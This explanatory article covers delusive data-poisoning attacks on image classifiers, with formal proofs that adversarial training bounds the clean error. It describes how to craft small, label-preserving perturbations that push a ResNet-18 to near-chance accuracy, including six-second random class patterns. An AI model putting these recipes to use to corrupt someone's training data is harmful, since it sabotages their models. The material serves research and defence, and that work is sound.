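# Delusive attacks on training data, and how adversarial risk bounds the damage

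## What is a delusive attack?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photos by what they show. It learns from examples labeled with the correct class. In a delusive attack, an attacker makes small changes to the training inputs so that a model trained on them fails on unaltered inputs. The changes are small enough that every label remains correct. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which covers any tampering with training data, but it is hard to notice because a picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labeled "frog".

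CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers commonly let the attacker change every number by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) adopted this limit in *Unlearnable Examples* because earlier work treats changes of that size as imperceptible to people. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) perturbed the CIFAR-10 training set within the same limit and then trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, in the usual way. The network classified 94.62% of clean test images correctly when trained on the original images, but only 9.40% after the most damaging of six attacks, slightly worse than guessing.

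### From worm signatures to deep networks

The name comes from computer security. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) studied systems that learn to recognise an internet worm, a program that spreads by sending copies of itself to vulnerable machines. Such a system gathers messages the worm has sent, looks for strings of bytes they share, and uses those strings as a signature for a filter. The adversary therefore supplies the training examples. They coined the term "delusive adversary" for someone who provides correctly labelled samples (every message labelled as a worm message really is one) but fills them with misleading features.

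Their clearest victim was the conjunction learner in Polygraph, a signature generator. This learner keeps every byte string that occurs in all the worm samples, and it blocks a message only if the message contains every one of them. In the "randomized red herring" attack, the worm's author picks α meaningless strings and puts each of them into each copy of the worm with probability p. A given string turns up in all of s training samples with probability p^s, so the signature picks up about α·p^s useless strings. The filter catches a fresh copy of the worm only if that copy happens to contain all of them. The share of copies that slip through is therefore

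F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 training samples, about 242 useless strings enter the signature and 70% of new copies escape. More samples eventually correct the signature, because fewer useless strings appear in every sample by chance, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues modelled this spread across a million vulnerable hosts. A worm that only scrambled its code from copy to copy infected 4,990 of them before the learner stopped it, while one that used red herrings with p = 0.999 infected 305,000.

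Red herrings had little effect on Polygraph's other main learner, a Bayesian one, which adds up the evidence from each string instead of requiring all of them to be present. A different attack, which used features taken from harmless traffic, did work on it. Correctly labelled data can therefore mislead a learner, but how badly depends on how the learner uses features that merely accompany the label.

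In the 2006 setting, a worm's author could append as many bytes as seemed practical. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) introduced a limit on the size of the changes in *Learning to Confuse*, which brought the idea to deep neural networks. Poisoning researchers had mostly asked how few examples an attacker needs to alter. Feng and colleagues let the attacker alter every example but limited how much each could change. They trained one network to produce the perturbations and a second to serve as the victim. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), the victim's clean accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. The same perturbed images also lowered the accuracy of networks with other designs. Feng and colleagues used the term "training time adversarial data", and Tao and colleagues pointed out that this threat is the delusive adversary of the worm paper.

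### The order of play

Tao and colleagues describe the attack as a game with a fixed sequence of moves:

1. The clean training set consists of n pairs (x, y), each an input with its label, drawn from the original distribution D.
2. The attacker replaces some or all of the inputs x by inputs x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε. Δ is a distance between inputs and ε is the attacker's budget. The labels stay as they were.
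3. The defender, who has only the perturbed set, trains a model f on it.
4. The model meets fresh, unperturbed data from D. The attacker wants its average loss there to be high, and the defender wants it to be low.

When the budget is 8/255 per colour value, Δ is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Other experiments use the ℓ2, or ordinary straight-line, distance.

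The average loss in the last step is the clean risk. If ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's answer f(x) is when the label is y, then

R(f, D) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

where E stands for the average over the distribution. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the clean risk is simply the error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus it. Standard training looks for the model with the lowest loss on the data as given. Under attack those data come from the perturbed distribution, D̂, so the defender makes R(f, D̂) small while caring about R(f, D). To speak of a perturbed distribution at all is to assume that the defender shuffles the examples, so that their order carries no information. An attacker who exploited the order in which a model sees its data would fall outside this analysis.

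Delusive attacks resemble three better-known attacks. In a test-time adversarial attack, the attacker perturbs the inputs to a finished model, whereas a delusive attack damages the model itself and leaves the test inputs alone. Label flipping corrupts the labels in the training set, so an expert can repair the damage by rechecking them, but the same expert would find nothing to correct in a delusive dataset. A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave when a chosen trigger pattern appears and otherwise preserves its accuracy on clean data, whereas a delusive attack aims to reduce that accuracy. Correct labels alone do not distinguish the two, since *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes "clean-label" backdoors alongside those with deliberately wrong labels.

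### A budget for whole distributions

The budget in the game applies to one input at a time. To state the attacker's problem for D and D̂ as wholes, Tao and colleagues use the infinity-Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution as a heap of sand, and a transport plan as a set of instructions for reshaping it into another heap. Each plan has a longest journey, the furthest that any grain has to travel. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, in the definition that *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) gives, is the smallest longest journey that any plan can achieve:

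W∞(D, D̂) = min over plans γ of the largest cost c(z, z′) among the pairs that γ matches

Each z is an input together with its label, z = (x, y). The cost c(z, z′) equals Δ(x, x′) if the two labels agree and is infinite if they differ. This enforces the rule about labels, because no plan with a finite cost can change a label from, say, cat to dog.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that W∞ depends only on the farthest distance that any probability mass moves, not on how much mass moves that far. If an attacker shifts 1% of the images by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average movement is only 0.005, so a limit on the average would allow large changes to a few images. A limit on W∞ applies however few images change, so it suits a budget that applies to every image. If each input moves by at most ε and keeps its label, pairing each image with its perturbed version moves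 no mass farther than ε, so W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε.

The attacker's problem now takes two lines:

maximise R(f_D̂, D) over all D̂ with W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε

where f_D̂ is the model f that minimises R(f, D̂)

In the first line, the attacker chooses the data, anticipating the defender's training run in the second line. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another.

The attacker's problem is very hard to solve when the victim is a neural network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker who perturbs them all has about 154 million numbers to choose. Scoring a single choice takes a complete training run. Improving it is harder still, because the attacker needs to know how changing a given pixel would change the trained network. That effect passes through thousands of training steps, and there is no formula for their result. Feng and colleagues found that when they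 updated the perturbing network and its victim in turn, neither stabilized. They had to let the victim train for a while, record its path, and then adjust the perturbing network along that path. Tao and colleagues timed this method at 7,411.9 minutes on CIFAR-10, a little over five days. Shortcuts that use one already trained network, or random patterns, took at most 38.5 minutes.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, describe solving the problem exactly as computationally prohibitive for neural networks. The attacks in the literature are therefore approximations, and the damage they do is a lower bound on what the budget allows. These attacks also assume that the defender uses standard training, as in the second line of the problem. If the defender trains in another way, that line changes, and perturbations tuned to the old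 one may become less effective.

### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

The alternative that matters most is adversarial training, which researchers developed against test-time attacks. It replaces the clean risk by the adversarial risk, in which each input counts at its worst nearby value:

R_adv(f, D) = E[ max of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

In this formula ε is the defender's budget, which the defender has to choose, possibly without knowing the attacker's. The two budgets are matched when they are equal and refer to the same distance. Adversarial risk is never lower than clean risk, because x itself is among the candidates for x′. For example, a model might label every number above zero "positive". If it classifies the point 0.2 correctly, that point adds nothing to the clean risk. But a budget of 0.3 allows the point to move to −0.1, where the model misclassifies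 it, so it counts as an error in the adversarial risk.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this definition into the standard training recipe. They look for the model parameters that make the adversarial risk as small as possible, which again nests one optimisation inside another: a search for the worst x′ near each training input, and a search for parameters that do well even there. For the inner search they use projected gradient descent. It starts from a point within the budget around x and repeats the step

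x′ ← Π( x′ + τ · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y)) )

The gradient ∇ℓ shows, for each colour value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The step moves every value by a small amount τ in the harmful direction, and Π clips the result back to within ε of the original input. After a few repetitions, the model trains on the altered image with its original label. The search follows the gradient, so it may miss the true worst case. In their experiments, however, restarts from many random points ended at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that much worse points are hard to find by this kind of search.

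A defender facing a delusive attack has no clean data to run this on, so she runs it on D̂. It is not obvious that this should help with accuracy on D, and Tao and colleagues proved a theorem about it.

Much of the explanation for why the attack and the defence work turns on a distinction from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function φ that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it tends to share the label's sign, so that

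E[ y·φ(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is a robust feature if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

E[ min over δ of y·φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but small perturbations can push that average agreement below zero, so that the feature indicates the wrong class. Suppose that in a certain patch of the image, cats were on average one brightness step lighter than dogs. That difference would help a classifier. An attacker who can change brightness by up to eight steps could reverse it, but could not remove a cat's ears. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

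### Poisoner or owner

Either side in this game could be in the right. The attacker may be a hostile supplier of data. Many companies scrape training sets from websites and users they know nothing about. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Checking the labels does not help such a company. Throwing out suspicious examples wastes data, and if the attacker has altered every example, it leaves nothing to train on.

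The person who perturbs the data may also own it. Feng and colleagues imagined a surveillance camera user altering stored footage so that a thief could not train a classifier on it. Huang and colleagues later made protection their sole purpose. They perturbed pictures so that they look normal on a social media profile but a network learns almost nothing from them, and named these pictures "unlearnable examples". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, count them among five families of image protection, alongside others such as filters against face recognition. They argue that lawsuits like *Getty Images v. Stability AI* respond to misuse after it happens, while an owner's technical options are only available before release. Once the picture is public, the owner cannot revise the perturbation, and anyone who collects the picture can process it and train on it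 however they like.

The terms "attacker" and "defender" are sometimes reversed in this literature. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) call the owner who perturbs the data the "defender" and whoever scrapes it and trains on it the "attacker". Their optimisation problem is still the bilevel one above, with a budget of 8/255, and they list "delusive attacks" among its names, along with "availability attacks" and "generalization attacks". In the game, the attacker is always the one who perturbs and the defender is always the one who trains, whatever their motives.

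The usual assumption is that the attacker controls the entire training set. This is true of an organisation that publishes a whole dataset, but not of a stranger who adds some pictures to a web-scale collection or a person protecting a family album. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues found that unlearnable examples cannot substantially reduce test accuracy when they make up only part of the training data.

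An effective defence helps a company with a poisoned dataset but hurts an artist who relied on the perturbation to stop models from learning from her work. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training defeats the protection provided by Huang and colleagues' noise, so a model can still learn from the pictures. The paper proposes a new kind of noise designed to protect images against adversarial training as well.

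## How can tiny changes to correctly labelled data ruin a classifier?

Small changes to training images are usually harmless. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise still reached 94.11% clean accuracy, compared with 94.45% when trained on the untouched images. The noise in a delusive attack doesn't need to be any larger, but it depends on the label. If every training picture of a frog carries the same faint trace, a network can learn to recognise the trace instead of the frog. It then fails on clean test pictures because they don't carry the trace.

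### Building the perturbations

Tao and colleagues compared five recipes of their own with the method of Feng and colleagues. Four of the five begin with a crafting model f_c, a network that the attacker trains on clean data in the ordinary way. In the first recipe, the attacker moves each image towards a wrong class t:

x′ = the input within ε of x that minimises ℓ(f_c(x′), t)

The attacker makes an adversarial perturbation, much like one used at test time, but puts the result in the training set with its correct label y. The perturbation moves each example towards a wrong class, which a fixed rule chooses based on the correct class. For example, every cat might move towards "dog" and every dog towards "frog".

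The second recipe replaces t with y in the formula. The resulting hypocritical perturbation makes f_c more confident in the correct class. Someone who checked the data by running a good classifier over it would find fewer mistakes than before.

Both recipes compute a separate perturbation for every image. The next two compute a single pattern u for each class and add it to all the images with that label:

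u = the pattern of size at most ε that minimises E[ ℓ(f_c(x + u), t) ]

As before, the adversarial version uses a wrong class t, which the hypocritical version replaces with y. The fifth recipe also uses one pattern per class but draws each pattern at random, so it needs no crafting model.

Feng and colleagues tackled the bilevel problem directly. They generated the noise with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it, here into a perturbation. Its last layer outputs ε·tanh(·), which keeps the noise between −ε and ε, within the budget. At each recorded step of the victim classifier's training, the attacker computes how the next update depends on the noise, then adjusts the autoencoder so that the updated victim has a higher loss on clean images. Feng and colleagues repeated this for 500 rounds, each with a new victim.

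Huang and colleagues used a simpler objective, which they called error-minimising noise:

min over θ of E[ min of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

θ stands for the parameters of the crafting model. The inner problem in this formula is a minimum, whereas in adversarial training it is a maximum. The attacker trains the model for a few steps on the perturbed images, then changes the noise to lower the loss further, and repeats both stages until the model makes almost no errors. The reasoning is that gradient descent changes a network only as much as is needed to lower the loss, so if the noise has already brought the loss close to zero, the victim learns little from the picture. The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class.

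### The damage to a ResNet-18

Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way on each perturbed version of CIFAR-10, with an attacker's budget of 8/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

| Perturbation | Patterns | Minutes to build | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.62% |
| Autoencoder | one per image | 7,411.9 | 15.76% |
| Adversarial | one per image | 38.5 | 15.70% |
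| Hypocritical | one per image | 38.5 | 61.35% |
| Shared adversarial | one per class | 30.5 | 9.40% |
| Shared hypocritical | one per class | 30.5 | 13.58% |
| Shared random | one per class | 0.1 | 10.12% |

Sharing a pattern across a class makes both the adversarial and the hypocritical attack stronger. The image-by-image hypocritical attack is by far the weakest of the six, although it resembles error-minimising noise, which lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues say the two methods differ in the model used to craft the noise. The hypocritical attack uses a network already trained on clean images, which has a low loss on most of them, so the noise may have little left to improve. Huang and colleagues develop the model and the noise together, and the model can come to depend on the noise from the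 start.

The adversarial result contradicts Huang and colleagues, who reported that adversarial noise computed separately for each image could not stop a network from learning. The results probably differ because Tao and colleagues searched harder for the noise, taking 100 gradient steps per image compared with Huang and colleagues' 20. Liu and colleagues point to later experiments by Fowl and colleagues in which 250 steps were enough to make such noise effective in training.

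### A random pattern is enough

The random attack does more damage than the autoencoder and takes about six seconds, compared with five days. The attacker needs only the labels, with no gradients or knowledge of the victim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data unlearnable, puts attacks built without gradients in a separate class called shortcuts. Another shortcut, the One-Pixel Shortcut, sets a few chosen pixels to extreme values and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

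A network can find a pattern that people cannot see. Let r be the pattern for frogs, with each of its 3,072 values drawn uniformly at random from −8 to 8. One test for the pattern subtracts an image's average value from each of its colour values, multiplies each result by the matching value of r, and adds up the products. The squared values of r average 64/3, so the pattern contributes about 3,072 × 64/3 = 65,536 to the total. The products from the original picture have random signs and mostly cancel. If its colour values typically lie 60 from their average, these products typically add up to around 15,000 in either direction. The pattern is therefore easy to detect, even though it changes no colour value by more than 8. The test is a weighted sum, which is the most basic operation in a neural network.

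A network may learn something useful about the pictures before it learns the added pattern. When Huang and colleagues trained a network on random class patterns, its clean accuracy collapsed only after about 15 passes through the data, so stopping early would have avoided much of the damage. Their error-minimising noise, however, kept clean accuracy low throughout training.

### Transfer between networks

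An attacker usually does not know which network the victim will train. To test whether this matters, Tao and colleagues built their perturbations with VGG-16 and trained four other networks on the result: VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. This experiment used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 instead of 8/255 per colour value. The attacks worked on all four networks, except that random patterns failed against DenseNet-121. Tao and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 is less prone to learning random patterns, but they did not investigate further.

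DenseNet-121 is vulnerable to some delusive attacks. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to build error-minimising noise, at 8/255, that lowered DenseNet-121's clean accuracy from 95.04% to 20.25%. They also computed class patterns on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and added them to the closest matching classes of CIFAR-10, which lowered the accuracy of three different networks to around 10%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise made by Feng and colleagues also misled random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks. Because these attacks work on such different models, the quirks of one network cannot explain them.

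### What the network learns instead

Feng and colleagues tested whether networks trained on perturbed images had learned the perturbations by showing them perturbations with no picture underneath. The CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 72.98% of the perturbations made for test images, but only 28.77% of the clean test images. The MNIST network correctly labelled 95.15% of the perturbations.

Zhu and colleagues found similar evidence when they perturbed only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. With error-minimising noise, accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 94.3% to 95.4%. The network had apparently learned to identify aeroplanes by the noise, so it assigned aeroplanes without noise to other classes.

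A network can depend heavily on the noise, even though the picture is still there to learn from, because non-robust features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues found this, and Tao and colleagues based their attacks on it. If the attacker moves every cat picture towards "dog", the training set contains cats with the non-robust features of dogs, all correctly labelled "cat", and the network learns that those features indicate a cat. A clean picture of a dog has the same features, so the network may call it a cat.

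This account predicts that a victim classifier can do worse than guessing, because it has learned a real pattern and attached it to the wrong class. This happened on MNIST when Feng and colleagues allowed larger changes, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, while guessing would give about 10%. In another version of the attack, they aimed to make the victim read each digit as the next one up, and it did so for 79.7% of clean test images. A network that had learned only to detect the added noise could not make such systematic mistakes on clean images.

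Reversed features cannot explain the effect of the random patterns, however, because these patterns do not occur in clean pictures of any class and so have no earlier meaning to reverse. Nor can they explain hypocritical perturbations, which strengthen features that already point to the correct class. In both cases the network must be leaving useful features of the picture unused. Tao and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn only the simplest feature that predicts the label.

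A dataset by Shah and colleagues shows how strong simplicity bias can be. Each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photo. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to identify the class. When Tao and colleagues trained three networks on these images, all of them scored at least 99.9% on similar test images. But when the digits were random and only the photo identified the class, accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing. One of the three networks was DenseNet-121, so its resistance to random patterns does not come from a general lack of simplicity bias.

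### Is the noise a linear shortcut?

Testing this account requires a definition of "simple". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, proposed linear separability, which means that a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by class using only a weighted sum of the colour values for each class. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, each with the label of its image. It fitted the noise of Feng and colleagues, the error-minimising noise and the targeted adversarial noise with 100% accuracy. It fitted untargeted adversarial noise, which moves images away from the correct class but not towards any particular other class, with 91.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

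This showed that separable noise was common among successful attacks, but the separability could have been a side effect. To test this, Yu and colleagues built separable noise from scratch. They scattered random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, assigned one class to each corner, and turned the points into image-sized patterns. This noise did as much damage as the existing attacks, so in their experiments linear separability was enough for a successful attack. Making the noise for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods took dozens of hours.

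Liu and colleagues went a step further and used a linear classifier to craft the noise. They designed the noise to let that classifier predict the label from it, and to make the picture itself uninformative to the classifier. Crafting the noise takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, and training on it lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. They also found that networks trained on this noise, or on that of earlier attacks, behave more like linear models, and they suggest that this is why the attacks work. This can only be part of the explanation. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on clean data reached 39.13%, so a network that had merely become linear should do considerably better than 12.77%.

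Autoregressive noise is the clearest evidence against linear separability as a general explanation. Each noise value is a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that depend on the class. Zhu and colleagues found that this noise lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%. Yet *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of the perturbations, which is lower than the figure Yu and colleagues obtained on clean photos. A two-layer convolutional network could separate them. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter across an image, so they are well suited to finding a rule about neighbouring pixels. The 2023 paper concludes that effective noise has to be simple, but not necessarily linearly separable.

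Which patterns count as simple therefore depends on the network being trained. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network without convolutions on data with the autoregressive noise, and it scored 56.75%, compared with 56.15% when trained on clean data. Adversarial noise also had almost no effect on that network, which scored 55.78%, but it reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.21%.

Zhu and colleagues count adversarial noise as a second exception to linear separability, but it is a weaker one. Without the pictures, their linear classifier fitted 86.53% of the perturbations, not far from what Yu and colleagues found. The fit dropped to 56.96% only when they added the perturbations to the pictures.

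### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure. A deep classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then applies a linear classifier to them. Let Z be the features of a clean image and Z′ those of its perturbed version. The mutual information between them is

I(Z, Z′) = E[ log( p(z, z′) / (p(z)·p(z′)) ) ]

where p(z, z′) is the probability density of the pair, and p(z) and p(z′) are the densities of each part alone. It is zero if the two are independent, and grows the more one of them reveals about the other. Zhu and colleagues argue that unlearnable examples work by reducing it. If a network responds mainly to the noise, the features of a perturbed frog should reveal little about the features of the same frog without noise.

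Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information along each direction with a histogram, and averaged the results. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. The table combines these estimates with their test of linear separability. The robust and stable types are later versions of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. The neural tangent attack replaces the victim with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

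| Noise | Linear fit to the noise | Mutual information | ResNet-18 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7122 | 94.45% |
| Random, per image | – | 0.6747 | 94.11% |
| Error-minimising | 99.32% | 0.6400 | 24.17% |
| Robust | 92.97% | 0.6290 | 22.94% |
| Neural tangent | 99.94% | 0.6126 | 23.11% |
| Transferable | 100.0% | 0.6094 | 11.25% |
| Game-theoretic | 98.92% | 0.5895 | 12.04% |
| Adversarial | 86.53% | 0.5871 | 11.21% |
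| Stable | 96.66% | 0.5747 | 14.78% |
| Autoregressive | 42.09% | 0.5622 | 17.41% |
| Mutual-information | 99.89% | 0.4969 | 9.95% |

Every attack lowers mutual information by more than random noise does. The rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy is 0.78, where 1 would mean that both put the types of noise in the same order. The correlation falls to 0.57 without the two extremes: random noise, which is not an attack, and the noise that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information. One mismatch is the autoregressive attack, which has the second-lowest mutual information but does less damage than five other attacks. Linear separability is a much worse predictor. Across the nine attacks, its correlation with the damage is only 0.03, compared with 0.70 for mutual information.

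Attacks that deliberately lower mutual information are better evidence than correlation alone that the drop causes the damage. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to the error-minimising objective, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own attack makes the features of all perturbed images in a class as similar as possible. When every frog image produces nearly the same features, those features identify the class but retain little else about the image.

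The measure also helps explain why shallow networks suffer less. Error-minimising noise lowered the clean accuracy of a linear classifier by 7 percentage points (39.13% to 32.09%), of a two-layer network by about 24 and of a ResNet-18 by about 70. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a weak classifier has less accuracy to lose. But the linear classifier also ended up more accurate than the ResNet-18 (32.09% against 24.17%), which would be odd if the noise were only a linear shortcut. Zhu and colleagues explain that a linear classifier works directly on colour values, and a change of 8/255 can remove only a little of the information in them. A deep network can amplify a small change from layer to layer until the features of the clean and perturbed images have little in common. Estimated mutual information fell by 0.0372 for the linear classifier and by 0.0722 for the ResNet-18, which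 is consistent with this explanation.

Mutual information is probably better seen as a measure of how far the noise has displaced the picture than as a rival to the shortcut account, because it does not identify which pattern the network has learned or why that pattern was easy to learn. The theory from Zhu and colleagues also does not establish that lower mutual information causes more errors. Under assumptions that include normally distributed features, they derive an upper limit on the error on clean data that rises as mutual information falls, but the actual error need not rise with it.

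In one of their own measurements, mutual information falls without a large loss of accuracy. When a ResNet-18 is trained adversarially on data with error-minimising noise, mutual information is 0.0731 lower than on clean data, almost the same drop as under standard training. Clean accuracy falls by only 0.53 percentage points, compared with 70.28 under standard training.

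## Why does adversarial risk on the perturbed data bound error on clean data?

A defender who has only perturbed images still knows one thing about the clean ones: each lies within the attacker's budget of its perturbed copy. If a model gives the right answer everywhere within that distance of the copy, it must also be right about the clean image. Tao and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. If W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε, then for every classifier f

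R(f, D) ≤ max of R(f, D′) over all D′ with W∞(D̂, D′) ≤ ε

and this maximum equals R_adv(f, D̂)

The defender cannot measure the clean risk on the left, but she can use her own data to estimate the adversarial risk R_adv(f, D̂) at the same budget ε. The maximum that links them is the highest clean risk f could have on any distribution within ε of D̂.

### Pairing each image with its copy

The inequality R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂) has a short proof that skips the maximum over distributions. Take a dataset of n images. The attacker has turned each clean image x_i into x̂_i, with Δ(x_i, x̂_i) ≤ ε, and kept the label y_i. Distance is the same in both directions, so x_i also lies within ε of x̂_i. For example, if the attacker raised a colour value from 120 to 128, a search that may change 128 by up to 8 covers everything from 120 to 136, including the original value. The clean image is therefore one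 of the candidates in the search for the worst case around its copy:

ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) ≤ max of ℓ(f(x′), y_i) over all x′ with Δ(x̂_i, x′) ≤ ε

Averaging both sides over the n images gives the result. The defender never has to work out which candidate is the original.

The two distributions don't specify which points correspond, so a transport plan has to pair them. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, use the fact that W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε exactly when some plan moves no point further than ε, with probability 1. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a proof that some plan always attains the smallest possible maximum distance. Without this result, the maximum distances of the infinitely many plans might approach ε without any plan reaching it. The condition includes "with probability 1" because *Distributionally Robust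 Optimization* defines the maximum distance as an essential supremum, which ignores any set of moves whose total probability is zero and which therefore cannot affect an average.

Let γ be such a plan, and draw from it a clean example (x, y) together with its partner (x̂, y). The labels agree because changing a label has infinite cost. Then

R(f, D) = E_γ[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

≤ E_γ[ max of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with Δ(x̂, x′) ≤ ε ]

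= R_adv(f, D̂)

The first line holds because the clean half of each pair follows D, and the last line holds because the perturbed half follows D̂. The inequality is the same as for the finite dataset.

The search has to include points at a distance of exactly ε. Attackers often use their whole budget, so a search that stopped just short of ε could miss the original image. The theorem therefore requires closed balls, which include their boundary. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) distinguishes these from open balls, which leave it out.

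The inequality also implies that a network with high error on clean data has high adversarial risk on the perturbed data. The ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on images with random class patterns misclassified 89.88% of clean test images. Suppose the same patterns are added to the test images. However well the network classifies the resulting images, its adversarial risk on them must be at least 89.88%, because an adversary with the same budget can subtract the patterns. Each misclassified clean image is then an adversarial example for its patterned version. Adversarial training searches for such examples around every training image, so it penalises a network that relies on the patterns.

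### The published proof

Tao and colleagues compare whole distributions instead of pairs of points. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is symmetric, because reversing a transport plan does not change the longest distance it moves any point. So if D̂ lies within ε of D, then D lies within ε of D̂. The clean distribution D is therefore one of the candidates D′ in the theorem, and the risk on it cannot exceed the maximum over all candidates.

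It remains to show that this maximum equals the adversarial risk. For that step, Tao and colleagues use a lemma from two earlier papers. For any distribution P,

sup of R(f, Q) over all Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε = R_adv(f, P)

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that no candidate exceeds. It is the maximum if some candidate reaches it. According to the lemma, two adversaries can do equal damage. One replaces P with a nearby distribution, and the other moves each example to the worst place within reach.

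An adversary who chooses the distribution Q can do no more damage than one who moves each example from P to the worst point within ε. The proof repeats the pairing argument, with Q in place of D and P in place of D̂. Some plan pairs each point of Q with a point of P at most ε away, so the loss at the point from Q is no higher than the worst loss within ε of the point from P.

The opposite inequality requires a distribution that does as much damage as the point-by-point adversary. For each example (x, y) from P, let m(x, y) be the input within ε of x at which the loss is highest. Let Q* be the distribution of the moved examples (m(x, y), y). No input has moved further than ε and no label has changed, so W∞(P, Q*) ≤ ε. The average loss on Q* is the average of the worst-case losses, which is R_adv(f, P).

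The bound on clean risk does not depend on this construction. Without it, the worst risk over nearby distributions might be lower than the adversarial risk, but the clean risk would still be below both. The construction matters for whether the adversarial risk is the right quantity for the defender to minimise.

### When the lemma holds

The construction of Q* can fail if there is no worst input. Suppose the loss rises towards 1 as x approaches 1 from below, but falls to 0 at x = 1 itself. If the search covers the interval from 0.5 to 1, it finds losses as close to 1 as it likes but never 1. Pydi and Jog avoid this problem by settling for nearly the worst. For any small δ > 0, they move each point to a place where the loss is within δ of the supremum. This produces a distribution Q_δ, still within ε of P, with

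R_adv(f, P) ≤ R(f, Q_δ) + δ

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the supremum over distributions equals the adversarial risk, even if no single distribution attains it. To ensure that some distribution does, the paper requires the loss to be upper semi-continuous in the input. This means that the loss at a point is never lower than any value it approaches as the input nears that point, which rules out the sudden fall in the example.

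A more technical difficulty is measurability. Probabilities are defined only for sufficiently regular sets, called measurable sets, and averages only for functions built on them. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the adversarial risk is the probability of landing within ε of a point that f misclassifies. The set of misclassified points may be measurable while the enlarged set, which contains every point within ε of it, is not. Pydi and Jog give an example using Borel sets, the standard measurable sets, which can be built from simple boxes in countably many steps. Some Borel sets inside a square have a projection onto one side that is not Borel. If the square is bent into half a cylinder of radius ε, the points on the cylinder's axis within ε of the bent set are exactly this projection, so enlarging the bent set by ε produces a set that is not Borel. Assigning probabilities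 to a larger family of sets, which includes all such enlargements, solves the problem.

The choice of a bad point near each x must be measurable too, or the moved points would not form a distribution. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that the supremum and the average can be exchanged if and only if two such conditions hold, measurable projection and a weak form of measurable selection. The weak form allows the choice to be random.

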